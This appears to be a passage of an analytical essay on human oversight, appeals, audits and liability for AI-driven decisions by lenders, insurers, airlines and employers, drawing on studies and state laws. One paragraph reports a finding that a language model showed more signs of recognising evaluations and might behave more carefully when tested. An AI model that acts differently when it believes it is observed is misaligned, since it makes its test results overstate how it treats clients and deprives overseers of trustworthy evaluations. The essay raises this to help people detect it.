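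A claims handler with a minute for each file is in a similar position on a smaller scale. When a wrongful refusal is discovered, the insurer can blame the handler, retrain them and leave the model unchanged, so that the next client with the same kind of claim is refused too.

One argument for human oversight is that somebody has to be responsible, and a named employee is easier to hold to account than a model. This is reasonable if the employee had a fair chance of catching the error. Otherwise, whoever decided how many files one person should check in an hour is responsible.

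### Giving overseers a better chance

Defenders of human oversight can fairly say that most of its failures come from doing it badly. They recommend giving reviewers better training, more time and real authority, and choosing more carefully which cases they review.

Training seems to work best when it includes the system's mistakes. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who had experienced failures of an automated aid during training later checked its advice more carefully, though not carefully enough to remove the risk of accepting wrong advice. A lender could train overseers on its own system's past errors. A general course on AI is less likely to help them recognise the type of form that the system tends to misread.

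Time helps overseers only if they use it to form their own view. An employer can encourage this by hiding the system's output until they have recorded a decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such measures in 2021 and found that they reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. An employer that adopted them would probably find that its staff disliked them too, and would probably have a higher wage bill.

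Performance targets can stop employees from using their **authority** to overrule an algorithm. In 2023 the medical news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, wanted its staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said that the algorithm was a guide and did not decide coverage. But 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so an employee who used their own judgement would soon miss the target.

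**Selective checking** is the most promising approach because it raises the error rate among the cases that overseers see. Suppose the system that makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions can flag 100 doubtful ones, which include 25 of the errors. If the same overseers still catch 40% of the errors they see and spoil 3% of the correct decisions, they remove 10 errors and add about 2. The total falls from 50 to about 42, compared with about 58 when they check everything. They also have ten times as long for each case. If the extra time let them catch 60% of the errors, the total would fall to about 37.

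The 25 errors that the system did not flag still reach clients, and they are the errors it made with the highest confidence. A model that had learned to treat a whole group of applicants unfairly might never flag any of its decisions about that group. A business should therefore also check a random sample of the unflagged decisions and compare results between groups.

These replies only partly answer Green. Each gives a reason to expect better oversight, but a business still has to show that its own overseers correct more errors than they introduce.

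### When systems outperform or outpace their overseers

As AI systems improve, the case for having a person approve every decision gets weaker, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions that the person could wrongly change. Overseers may also get worse at finding the remaining errors, because people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

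That isn't a reason to remove people altogether. Checking might still help if it focused on a group of clients for whom the system is often wrong. An overseer may also have information the system lacks, such as a client's explanation over the phone for a gap in employment. And a good system can suddenly become a bad one. If a faulty update raised the error rate from 1% to 20%, a lender that made 1,000 decisions a day would get 200 a day wrong until somebody noticed. Somebody watching the daily refusal rate would probably notice sooner than a clerk looking at one file at a time.

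Overseers may also have too many decisions to check properly. Five overseers who each work seven hours a day have 2,100 minutes between them. If an insurer's system handles 2,000 claims a day, they have about a minute for each. At 20,000 claims a day, they have about six seconds for each, and approval becomes a formality. If a careful check takes ten minutes, they can properly check 210 claims a day, or about 1% of the 20,000.

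Checking 1% of claims corrects almost none of the errors, but it can reveal a fault that affects many clients. Suppose the system misreads a common form in one claim in a hundred, and the overseers notice the mistake 40% of the time. If they check 210 claims a day, their chance of finding the fault is 57% on the first day (1 − 0.996²¹⁰) and almost 99% over a five-day week. The insurer can then search its records and correct every claim with the same fault, including those of clients who never complained.

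This works only if the insurer can undo its decisions. A claimant can wait a week for a corrected payment, perhaps with some hardship, but an airline can't put a passenger on a flight that has already left. The airline would do better to let its AI agent settle small refunds alone and save its employees' time for rebookings that nobody can reverse.

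## Clients' own control, and how human involvement affects their trust

An employee who checks a decision answers to the business. Some laws also give clients control of their own, in up to four forms:

- *Refusal*: the client declines automated treatment, and the business decides another way.
- *Correction*: the client gets false data about them changed.
- *Addition*: the client supplies facts that the business didn't have.
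- *Reconsideration*: a person examines the decision again and can change it.

One of these may be of little use without the others. Suppose an insurer refuses to cover a homeowner because a model scores the risk of future claims at 71 out of 100, and the insurer's limit is 60. The file lists two claims for water damage, but the previous owner made one of them. The homeowner has also replaced all the pipes, but the file has no record of this.

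If each past claim adds 8 points, correcting the record would lower the score to 63, and the insurer would still refuse. The model has no field for new pipes, so only a person who can override the score could consider them. If the insurer corrects the record without recalculating the score, the correction won't affect this application. If the homeowner had refused automated treatment at the start, a human underwriter might have read the same faulty file.

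### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's rules require a business that uses automated technology for significant decisions to let clients opt out or, as Zweifel-Keegan explains, appeal to a person with authority to overturn the result. The business chooses which to offer. If it offers an appeal, the reviewer must consider any information the client sends in.

Neither is required when a business makes admission or hiring decisions and uses the technology solely to assess how well someone would perform, as long as it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers allocating work and setting pay. Many job applicants lose out under these exceptions, though borrowers and patients do not.

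A right to appeal a model's decision can be better for clients than a right to opt out and have a person decide instead. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants, and its loan officers wrongly refuse 15%. A creditworthy applicant who opts out has a 15% chance of being wrongly refused. If the applicant lets the model decide and appeals any refusal to a reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong refusals, the chance is 6%. Applicants who can appeal also see the model's decision first, so they can keep an approval and contest only a refusal.

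The comparison changes if the appeal takes two months and the house sells in the meantime, if the loan officers are better than the model, or if the client objects to automated judgement itself. Opting out after processing has begun doesn't help much, because the business has up to 15 business days to stop, and a lender may well have decided by then.

In *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog fears that companies will avoid the opt-out by having people monitor decisions "in name only". The rules set a stricter test of human involvement than that, but a client who was never offered an opt-out cannot easily find out whether anyone met it.

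### Colorado's right to review

Colorado's act contains no opt-out. After an adverse outcome, a client can ask how to obtain and correct the personal data behind the decision, and can request meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act doesn't define that phrase, though the Attorney General's rules could narrow it.

Taken literally, the phrase could exclude the clients with the least money. If a careful review costs a lender $60 in staff time and a small loan earns it $40, the lender could argue that reviewing the refusal makes no commercial sense. It would have trouble arguing this about a mortgage. The limit has some merit, since a lender that had to review every refused $200 loan might stop making such loans. But a cheaper review, such as checking one disputed fact against one document, would often be enough.

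The act doesn't require a business to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". This exemption is reasonable, because nobody can yet show that a forecast about next year is false, and a refused client would want a higher score whether or not the original was wrong. But a score calculated from a false record is also wrong, and the act doesn't clearly require the business to recalculate it. A reviewer who looked at the primary evidence, as the act requires, should notice the problem, but only if the client gets a review. Businesses must keep records of their compliance for three years, which may help to establish what data the system used.

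| Client's power | California's rules | Colorado's act |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes, unless the business offers an appeal or an exception applies | No |
| Correction | Not in these rules, but under the state's general privacy law | Yes for personal data, no for scores and predictions |
| Addition | As part of an appeal | Not stated, though a reviewer must consider relevant, available evidence |
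| Reconsideration | If the business chooses to offer an appeal | After an adverse outcome, if commercially reasonable |

### The refused homeowner in each state

These California rules give the homeowner no right to opt out or appeal. Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* lists the financial services they cover as loans, money transfers, deposit and checking accounts, check cashing and instalment plans. The first draft of the rules included insurance, but the California Privacy Protection Agency then narrowed the definition of a significant decision, as its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) records.

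An older California law on insurance information does let the homeowner ask for the reasons for the refusal and dispute the false claim record. If the insurer won't correct the record, the homeowner can add a statement of disagreement to the file. The law therefore covers correction and, to some extent, addition, but it doesn't require anyone to reconsider the refusal.

In Colorado, if the act automatically treats an insurer as compliant, the homeowner can't use it to demand a review. Any other insurer must send a notice explaining the rights to correction and review, and presumably has to honour them. The homeowner could then show that the previous owner made the claim, send the plumber's invoice and ask a person to look at both. With a year's premium at stake, the insurer would struggle to argue that a half-hour review is commercially unreasonable.

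If a bank had refused the same person a mortgage on the same house, both states' rules could have applied. In the EU, the GDPR lets people correct their data whether a person or a machine made the decision. It also lets them give their view, obtain human intervention and contest the result, but only if the decision was solely automated. A European insurer that involves an underwriter from the start may therefore owe the homeowner less afterwards.

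### Whether human involvement makes decisions seem fairer

In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether they would prefer a human or an algorithm to make ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred a human. Some participants also read a short note about the human's expertise or the data behind the algorithm.

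A preference stated in advance may not predict how people react to an actual result. In *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), Yalcin, Lim and colleagues ran ten studies of reactions to decisions such as whether to accept an application. People reacted less warmly to good news from an algorithm than from a person. With bad news, the source made much less difference. Managers had predicted otherwise. Yalcin and colleagues suggest that applicants like to take credit for an acceptance, which is easier if a person has judged them, but can blame a refusal on anybody or anything.

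The most useful experiment for refused borrowers separates explanation, oversight and appeal. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people about Kim, whom a bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. Different participants read different versions:

- The bank either explained the refusal, with the weight of each factor and what would have changed the outcome, or only listed the information it had asked for.
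- The system either decided alone or passed cases to an employee when its confidence was low.
- Kim either couldn't contest the refusal, could object and send new information to the same decision-maker, or could have a new person decide again from the old information.

Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure. The right to contest had a large effect, with a partial eta squared of 0.14, meaning it accounted for 14% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. For human oversight, the figure was below 0.01, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it made one. Explanations affected a separate rating of how fairly the bank had informed Kim (0.22).

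The two kinds of appeal did about equally well, although one of them could send Kim back to the system that had just refused the loan. Participants apparently cared more that Kim could object than about who would hear the objection. However, an exploratory analysis found that they considered a new human reviewer more ethical.

Even with an appeal, participants didn't think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's chance to be heard at −1.84 with no appeal, −0.81 with the chance to send new information and −0.65 with a new reviewer. Some wanted Kim to be able to talk to somebody. Nobody in the experiment had lost a loan, so these are onlookers' ratings.

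A later experiment found large effects of human involvement. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. In one version, an AI system alone decided whether to send a warning letter. In the other, a civil servant decided after considering the system's output. Participants rated the civil servant with AI well above AI alone on ability (eta squared 0.32), benevolence (0.18) and, in an exploratory analysis, integrity (0.24). They also rated the process 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. Even with the civil servant, the average benevolence rating was below the midpoint, at −0.49, compared with −1.68 for AI alone.

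The two results may differ because the person had a different role in each. Kim's bank brought in an employee for doubtful cases, while the civil servant made every decision. The 2025 paper also cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which a human supervised every algorithmic decision, and this didn't make the process seem fairer either. So human involvement may reassure people only when the person makes the decisions rather than supervising them. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure, including what participants rated and whether a bank or a city was deciding.

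People may also want a human reviewer for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that a human reviewer seems easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. A client with a good case that doesn't fit the form has reason to want a reviewer they can influence, but so does a persuasive client with a bad case, and a reviewer who gives way to both doesn't improve the decisions.

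### Letting people adjust the result

Research on forecasting suggests that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they have even a little control over its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict students' test scores and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect statistical model. When people couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. The people who could make adjustments also forecast better, because more of them used the model, which was more accurate than they were.

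In a second study, about 70% of participants chose the model, regardless of whether they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10, 5 or 2 points.

Later work mostly supports the finding. Gubaydullina and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 and again found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could slightly change its output. Letting them influence its input had only a limited effect. Cheng and Chouldechova's 2023 replication mostly confirmed the effect of adjusting the output but ran into reproducibility problems. In their study, letting people choose the training algorithm also helped, but letting them change the inputs didn't.

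Participants in these experiments used a model to make forecasts, which is closer to an employee's position than a client's. If clients react the same way, the second study suggests that a little control could lead them to accept a poor offer. For example, an insurer might offer €1,000 for damage worth €2,000 and let the client raise the offer by up to 2%. The client might feel more in control and settle for €1,020, which is still €980 less than the damage. Correcting a false record gives clients influence over the inputs to a decision. This may satisfy them less than adjusting the offer, but it could be worth far more.

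### How many people appeal, and how many win

Some of the best public figures on appeals come from American health insurance, though many of the refusals they cover have nothing to do with AI. The health research organisation KFF found that people with plans from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused in-network claims in 2023. Insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals.

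According to KFF, insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023 under Medicare Advantage, the private plans for mostly older Americans. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

Appeals evidently work for many of the people who make them. It is tempting to conclude that about four in five refusals were wrong, but the people who appeal aren't a random sample. They are likelier to have a strong case, a determined doctor or the time to argue. Two invented insurers can have identical appeal statistics and very different error rates:

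| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 60 | 500 |
| Appeals | 50 | 50 |
| Successful appeals | 40 | 40 |
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 20 | 460 |

The Medicare Advantage figures alone are consistent with almost any error rate among refusals. Of all refusals, 11.7% were appealed, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded, so successful appeals amount to 9.6% of refusals. If every appeal was decided correctly, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.6%, if every unappealed refusal was right, to 97.9%, if every unappealed refusal was wrong. Even 9.6% may be too high, because some appeals succeed only when a doctor sends a missing document, and the insurer's original decision may have been reasonable without it.

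Finding the error rate requires examining refusals that nobody appealed. The US health department's inspector general did roughly this in 2022, using a random sample of Medicare Advantage refusals from one week in June 2019. Of the refused requests for advance approval, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules, which is a lot of patients but far fewer than four in five.

People make the same mistake when they argue about AI. A 2023 lawsuit over UnitedHealth's use of an algorithm to predict how long patients need care alleged that the algorithm had a 90% error rate, because patients won more than nine in ten of their appeals. It also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those numbers, about 0.18% of refusals were overturned on appeal. The algorithm could still be very bad or fairly good, because the figures don't show how many of the other refusals were wrong.

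Low appeal rates don't show that clients are satisfied. In a 2023 KFF survey, about six in ten insured adults didn't know they had a legal right to appeal.

### Whether a human in name only reassures clients

The experiments give some support to the worry that a business could easily gain trust by involving a person who changes almost nothing. Participants in the 2025 rental study were not told how often the civil servant disagreed with the system, or how often those disagreements were right. They gave higher ratings after reading only that a person considered the output and used their own judgement. That description would largely fit the bank and personnel professionals in the European Commission's experiment too, who followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one.

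Appeals carry a similar risk. Participants thought the bank's procedure was fairer because Kim could appeal, although they did not learn whether such appeals ever succeed. A lender could therefore advertise a right of appeal, make it tedious to use and still get most of the gain in perceived fairness.

But this worry can be overstated. Oversight did not improve the bank's ratings in 2023, and it slightly lowered ratings of the procedure's consistency and freedom from bias, so clients aren't reassured by every mention of a human. The experiments show that a description can raise ratings without evidence of performance. But none of them varied both the description and the reviewer's performance, so they don't show that clients would stay reassured after dealing with a useless reviewer. EDPS's *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, already warns that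 adding a human is not a safeguard in itself.

Researchers could directly test whether a reviewer's real power affects clients' trust by randomly assigning refused clients to a reviewer who has such power or to one who nearly always confirms the system's decision, and describing both in the same words. If clients trusted the two equally, their trust would be coming from the description rather than the reviewer's power. This would be hard to justify with real borrowers, since some would get a sham review, but researchers could use paid participants who stand to lose part of their fee.

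### Telling real control from its appearance

Clients have real control if their actions change a decision when it should change. A business can check this by sending test cases through its own appeals process. Some would contain a planted error and a document proving it, and others a correct refusal and a well-written but irrelevant complaint. If reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones, clients have real control. If they reverse 50% of both, clients have some influence, but it doesn't depend on whether they are right. If they reverse 2% of both, appealing rarely changes the outcome.

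Other evidence depends on which power the business claims to offer. For corrections, it should be able to say how often it recalculated the score afterwards and how often the decision changed. For opt-outs, it should compare waiting times, prices and approval rates with those of similar clients who accepted automation, because an opt-out that adds six weeks to the wait may be a penalty. For appeals, it should publish how many clients were refused and how many started, finished and won an appeal. It should also have someone independent re-examine a random sample of uncontested refusals.

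Satisfaction surveys can't replace any of this, because clients may be satisfied with a review that ignored their evidence. The homeowner might be satisfied with a friendly reviewer who listened for twenty minutes and then confirmed the refusal without opening the plumber's invoice.

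## Test results, audits and liability as grounds for trust

Clients who can't follow a model's reasoning could still have good reason to trust it if they had evidence that it is rarely wrong. That evidence might be an error rate the business publishes, an independent auditor's report or a certificate. Clients may also accept some risk of error because somebody else will pay for the mistakes.

### What a clean sample shows

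Suppose an insurer has experts redo a random sample of 300 of last month's claim decisions, and they find no errors. As with the first 100 patients in Utah's prescription pilot, a clean record can't rule out some errors. But if the system got 1% of decisions wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be about 4.9% (0.99³⁰⁰), so the insurer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%.

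If *n* random checks find no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*. The limit is the error rate *p* at which *n* checks would have only a 5% chance of finding no errors, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so *np* is about 3. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without an error.

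If the experts do find errors, the limit is well above the rate in the sample.

| Errors in 300 checks | Rate in the sample | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

The 95% describes how often the method works, so a system that gets 1% of decisions wrong will still produce a clean sample, one with no errors, about one time in twenty. If an insurer drew twenty samples from such a system, it would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one clean sample (1 − 0.951²⁰), and it could publish only that one. A client can't detect this from the published figure. An outsider could prevent it by choosing the sample, or by making the insurer register each check before doing it.

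### How a good error rate can mislead

If only 30 of the 300 checked decisions concerned freelancers, the error rate for freelancers could be nearly 10%. To promise them a rate below 1%, the insurer would need to check about 300 claims from freelancers and find no errors. Making the same promise to ten groups would take about 3,000 checks, which is one reason businesses tend to publish averages.

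An error rate also applies only to the period and the version of the system that were tested. A credit model that did well while most borrowers had steady work may do worse in a recession. If an airline replaces the language model behind its agent, earlier checks do not count as tests of the new model, even if passengers see the same name and logo. A useful error rate therefore comes with the version, the dates, the number of checks and a definition of an error.

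Some language models can also recognise that they are being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it treats clients, and more tests of the same kind won't correct the error. The finding doesn't prove that Astra makes more mistakes at work than in tests.

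A simple scorecard can't behave differently when it is being tested, because it gives the same score for the same facts whoever is asking. For an AI agent, the best protection is to check a random sample of real conversations afterwards, because there was no test for the agent to recognise when they took place.

### A market for lemons

When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they will pay only for average quality. Good products usually cost more to make, so some of their sellers leave the market. Average quality then falls, buyers offer even less, and more of those sellers leave. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car.

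In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how buyers behave when AI systems are the product. Their 330 participants made 30 decisions each, judging whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for right answers. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15% of the time.

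Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which revealed only some of the lemons because a third of them scored as well as the good systems. A final group, with nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which revealed every lemon.

Based on earlier studies, the researchers assumed people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. The table compares that rate with what participants could expect from delegating, and shows how many more right answers they gave when they could see accuracy scores.

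| Lemons among the ten | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a system with a high score is right | Extra right answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

With six lemons, the score made delegating worthwhile when it would otherwise have been a mistake, but with nine, participants were better off relying on their own judgement than on even a high-scoring system. The value of a good score therefore depends on how many bad systems also get one, which a client looking at a single product can't see.

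Participants who saw accuracy scores delegated about as often as those who did not, but they chose better systems. Those who saw no scores learned little from 30 rounds of feedback. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many.

In the same market, people who could see everything got about three more decisions in ten right than people who saw nothing. Yet those who could see everything delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, when they could always pick a system that was right 90% of the time. Delegating every decision would have earned them about a fifth more. So clients may turn down a system that deserves their trust, even when they have conclusive evidence that it does.

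These results apply best to clients who can choose, such as a company comparing AI bookkeeping services. A borrower can't pick a different model at the same bank. The scores in the experiment were also accurate, whereas a real seller can choose which test results to publish. Erlei and colleagues cite evidence that compulsory disclosure helps in other markets, such as findings that prominent hygiene grades improve restaurants' practices and lead customers to choose cleaner ones. But public ratings also led some health-care providers to avoid risky patients. A lender that had to publish its error rate might likewise turn away applicants who are hard to assess.

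### New York City's hiring audits

An auditor could check the figures that clients can't. New York City has required such audits for some hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

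The employer therefore chooses the auditor and normally pays for the audit. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, race and ethnicity by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. DLA Piper's list of duties includes no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, though it might face a discrimination claim.

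The audit does not measure whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would get ratios close to 1. A rejected candidate can learn from an excellent audit that the tool treated the groups similarly, but not whether it judged anyone correctly.

The ratio can miss a lot even as a measure of fairness. When a tool gives candidates scores instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this comparison can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores how scores differ elsewhere in the range. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is a perfect 1, but if men have the 20 highest scores and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview. The researchers worked for Holistic AI, a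 firm that sells audits and might gain from more demanding ones, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

The city's rules require auditors to use historical data from the employer's use of the tool or, sometimes, from other employers' use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave much of the rest to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore both follow the rules and reach different results on the same tool.

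Many employers may never commission an audit. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, and only nineteen audits appeared in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). A candidate who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers itself exempt or is breaking the law.

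New York State's Comptroller examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department was relying on complaints to find violations, and candidates rarely have enough information to complain.

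The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division that can handle data-heavy investigations. These changes should help, but someone would have to repeat the Comptroller's review to show that the audits have improved.

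### California's voluntary audits

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring most businesses to hire one. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. A state agency has until 2028 to write the criteria. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers and deployers don't have to use one. Those that do can choose their own assessor and pay it market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

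AB 1405 concerns audits of the controls a business needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only auditors on a public register may do these audits. They can't audit their own work, or assign anyone who was employed by the business in the previous year and had a significant role in the audited activity during that time. Their reports must describe any problems and anything the auditors could not examine. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the business for a year after the audit, but the final law only stops individuals from seeking one while they are working on the audit.

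| | New York City | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, for covered hiring tools | No | Only if another law requires it |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The employer | The business being assessed | The business being audited |
| What does the auditor check? | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | The risks of an AI system | Controls needed to comply with state law |
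| Who must receive the results? | The public, as a summary | Nobody outside the business | The business |

The organisations that SB 813 covers must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding, but not on whether a particular lender's model passed. A lender could therefore commission an assessment, get a bad result and tell nobody. If it publishes only good results, clients can infer something from its silence, but only if they know that an assessment took place.

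The ban on fees that depend on the result removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor who gives a client a failing result this year may not be hired next year. Suppose five auditors would report a serious flaw in a lender's model and a sixth would overlook it. A lender that can talk to all six before choosing could hire the sixth, so the five honest auditors don't protect borrowers. A regulator could assign auditors at random, or recheck a sample of their work as the Comptroller did in New York.

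Another new California law requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent audits of their compliance with its child-safety rules (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). SB 813 and AB 1405 impose no such duty on lenders or insurers.

A certificate gives clients even less information than an audit summary, because it reduces the findings to a pass. It can still help somebody who would never read the report, provided that bad systems fail. An early draft of SB 813 would also have given certificates legal force. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if somebody sued over an injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. Victims would have had to overcome the decision of a certifier that the developer had picked. In the final law, an audit is "relevant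 to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

### The airline that had to answer for its chatbot

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, gives clients a different reason for trust. If a business has to compensate them when its answer is wrong, they can rely on the answer without checking how the business produced it.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, applied this to an airline's chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. The airline refused the refund, though an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading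 words".

The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. It also held that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$812.02, which covered C$650.88 in damages, C$125 in tribunal fees, and interest.

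Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. None of this required knowing how the chatbot worked, which the airline never explained. A screenshot was enough to prove what the chatbot had written, and the airline's own web page proved that the reply was wrong.

Few victims of a bad AI-driven decision have such good evidence. A screenshot of a loan refusal, for example, doesn't show that the model misjudged the borrower. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts. It was based on a lack of reasonable care, so an airline that had tested its agent thoroughly might have a better defence against a similar claim.

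### What the EU's product liability rules leave out

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a person can claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's summary states that it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Older systems stay under the old rules unless an update or their own continued learning changes them so much that they count as new products.

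For most of the decisions that businesses make about clients, however, the directive offers nothing. Article 6 in the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) limits compensation to losses that result from these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the product itself and property used only for work
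- destruction or corruption of data not used for work

According to the directive's introduction, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. If a defective AI system gives a patient the wrong drug, the patient may be able to recover lost wages along with compensation for the injury. A borrower who pays too much interest because a model misread a payslip has lost only money and can't use the directive. The same applies to a passenger in Moffatt's position. Companies can't use it either, because only natural persons can claim. They all have to rely on contract law, data protection law, discrimination law or national negligence rules, which the directive leaves in place.

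This is unfortunate for financial clients, because the directive deals well with the difficulty of proving that an AI system was at fault. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence in an easily understood form, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. If proof is still excessively difficult because the system is complex, the claimant need only show that a defect was likely, and can win without explaining how the AI works. Lawmakers could adopt similar rules for loans and insurance without making every bad credit decision a product defect.

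### Whether liability can replace transparency

A business that would rather not explain its model could use liability to argue that it shouldn't have to.

1. A business that must pay for the harm its wrong decisions cause will prevent every error that is cheaper to prevent than to compensate.
2. Clients who receive full compensation are no worse off for the remaining errors.
3. So clients don't need to know how the business makes its decisions.

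Liability puts the cost of errors on the party best able to test the system. It works however complex the model is, and it lets the business keep its trade secrets. But both premises of the argument fail unless clients notice the harm, can prove it and can afford to claim.

Suppose a faulty model costs 1,000 clients €600 each, for a total of €600,000. If half of them notice, 40% of those claim and 60% of the claims succeed, the business pays 120 clients a total of €72,000. A €200,000 repair would prevent the entire €600,000 loss, but the business saves €128,000 by leaving the fault alone. To make the business bear the full loss, a court would have to award each successful client €5,000 for a loss of €600.

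For many clients, the hardest part is noticing that a decision was wrong. Moffatt learned that the chatbot was wrong when the airline refused the refund. But a borrower who pays 12% interest instead of 9% because of a faulty score may never learn that 9% was available. Someone rejected by a model because of their religion will get a plausible letter about debt. These clients need some transparency before liability can help them.

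Clients can prove an error much more easily when they can save a copy of what the business promised than when the error shows up only in a comparison with other clients, as discrimination usually does. Courts can compel a business to hand over its records, but only if the business kept them and somebody has already found enough reason to sue.

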